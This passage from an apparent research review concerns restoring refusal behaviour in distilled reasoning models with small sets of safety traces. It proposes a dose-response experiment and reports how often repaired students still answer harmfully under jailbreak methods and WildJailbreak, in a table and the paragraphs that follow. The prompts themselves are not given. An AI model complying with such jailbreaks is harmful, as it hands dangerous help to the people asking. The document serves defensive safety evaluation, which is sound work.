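The way to separate reactivation from new learning is to give the same dose to students whose starting models had and had not been through safety training:

1. Take pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version, and fine-tune both on the same mathematics traces until they are equally good at mathematics.
2. Measure how often each model refuses before and after this training.
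3. Train each student on 10, 50, 200 or 1,000 safety traces, with several random seeds.
4. Test them on harmful requests from categories that the traces left out, and on harmless lookalikes.
5. Using the same doses, teach fresh copies of both students an arbitrary new refusal, such as declining questions about gardening.

Let $n_{\text{chat}}$ and $n_{\text{pre}}$ be the numbers of safety traces that the two students need to reach 90% refusals. The saving from earlier safety training is

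$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{chat}}}{n_{\text{pre}}}$$

If the student that began as a chat model needs 20 traces and the other needs 100, that 80% reduction would be good evidence of reactivation. The gardening rule guards against a false positive, because a chat model may be faster to learn any rule about how to respond. If both students need about the same number, the traces are either teaching both something new or reactivating refusals that both learned in pretraining. The measurements in step 2 would help to tell these apart.

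Li and colleagues' repair comes close to this control because it covered both OpenThinker-7B and DeepSeek's students. But it left harmful answers at 0% or 1% in all four models, so the experiment couldn't have detected a difference in how much training each one needed. Testing a range of smaller amounts of training could reveal such a difference.

Lee and colleagues assume that a student keeps safety knowledge from earlier training, and warn that this assumption may fail for models that never had any. Yet when DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students were instructed to refuse, the classifier accepted 97% and more than 99% of their responses to harmful prompts, respectively. These students can write refusals even though their starting models had no safety training. They did not refuse consistently without the instruction, and training on their own traces only partly corrected this. Averaged over three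 tests, harmful answers fell by 32% in the 7B student and 52% in the 8B student, compared with 78% in Qwen3-8B. Earlier safety training might explain Qwen3-8B's larger improvement, but so might many other differences between the model families.

### Unfamiliar and disguised requests

Repaired students do worse when a request doesn't resemble their training data. Yong and Bach tested their 50 traces against three general jailbreak methods and WildJailbreak, and repeated the experiment with a Llama student.

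| Harmful answers | s1.1-7B | With 50 safety traces | Llama student | With 50 safety traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (StrongREJECT) | 80% | 5% | 82% | 8% |
| The same requests with a jailbreak | 85–92% | 14–17% | 87–94% | 14–17% |
| WildJailbreak | 91% | 20% | 94% | 25% |

The repair also reduces harmful answers to jailbreaks that none of the 50 traces contained, so the students learned more than to refuse familiar wording. After the repair, they still give three to four times as many harmful answers on WildJailbreak as on plain requests.

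More of the same data barely helps. Using all 1,000 STAR-1 traces lowered the Llama student's harmful response rate on WildJailbreak from 24.6% to 21.4%, and Yong and Bach conclude that safety training needs adversarial examples. But adversarial examples alone aren't enough, since the model trained on SafeChain, which takes its prompts from WildJailbreak, still answered 47.0% of the test harmfully. The best method in the comparison, RECAP, had a rate of 11.3%. Its training uses flawed reasoning, which may better prepare a model for when its own reasoning starts to go wrong.

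WildJailbreak is also a weaker test of how well SafeChain, Yin and colleagues' selection, and training students on their own traces work on unfamiliar requests, because all three used prompts from it. WildChat, a set of real user conversations, is more informative for STAR-1. The repaired students gave safe responses 87–92% of the time on WildChat, compared with 93–100% on StrongREJECT. These tests used single requests, mostly in English, so they don't show how well the repairs hold up in other languages or long conversations.

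### Safety traces from the start

Yong and Bach urge developers to include safety traces in reasoning training from the start, and criticise open projects that train for capability alone. At 50 safety traces per thousand, the added burden is negligible, but it is unclear how many developers of small reasoning models now include them.

It is also unclear how many safety traces a larger training set needs. Fifty traces made up about 5% of the data for s1.1-7B. In a set the size of DeepSeek's, the same share would be about 40,000 traces, while with only 50, one would appear about every 250 training steps. Fifty might still be enough if the absolute number matters, but if the other examples weaken refusals between safety traces, the share matters more. A developer who doesn't know which is true can save the safety traces for a short final stage, as Wang and colleagues in effect did with DeepSeek's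 finished distilled models.
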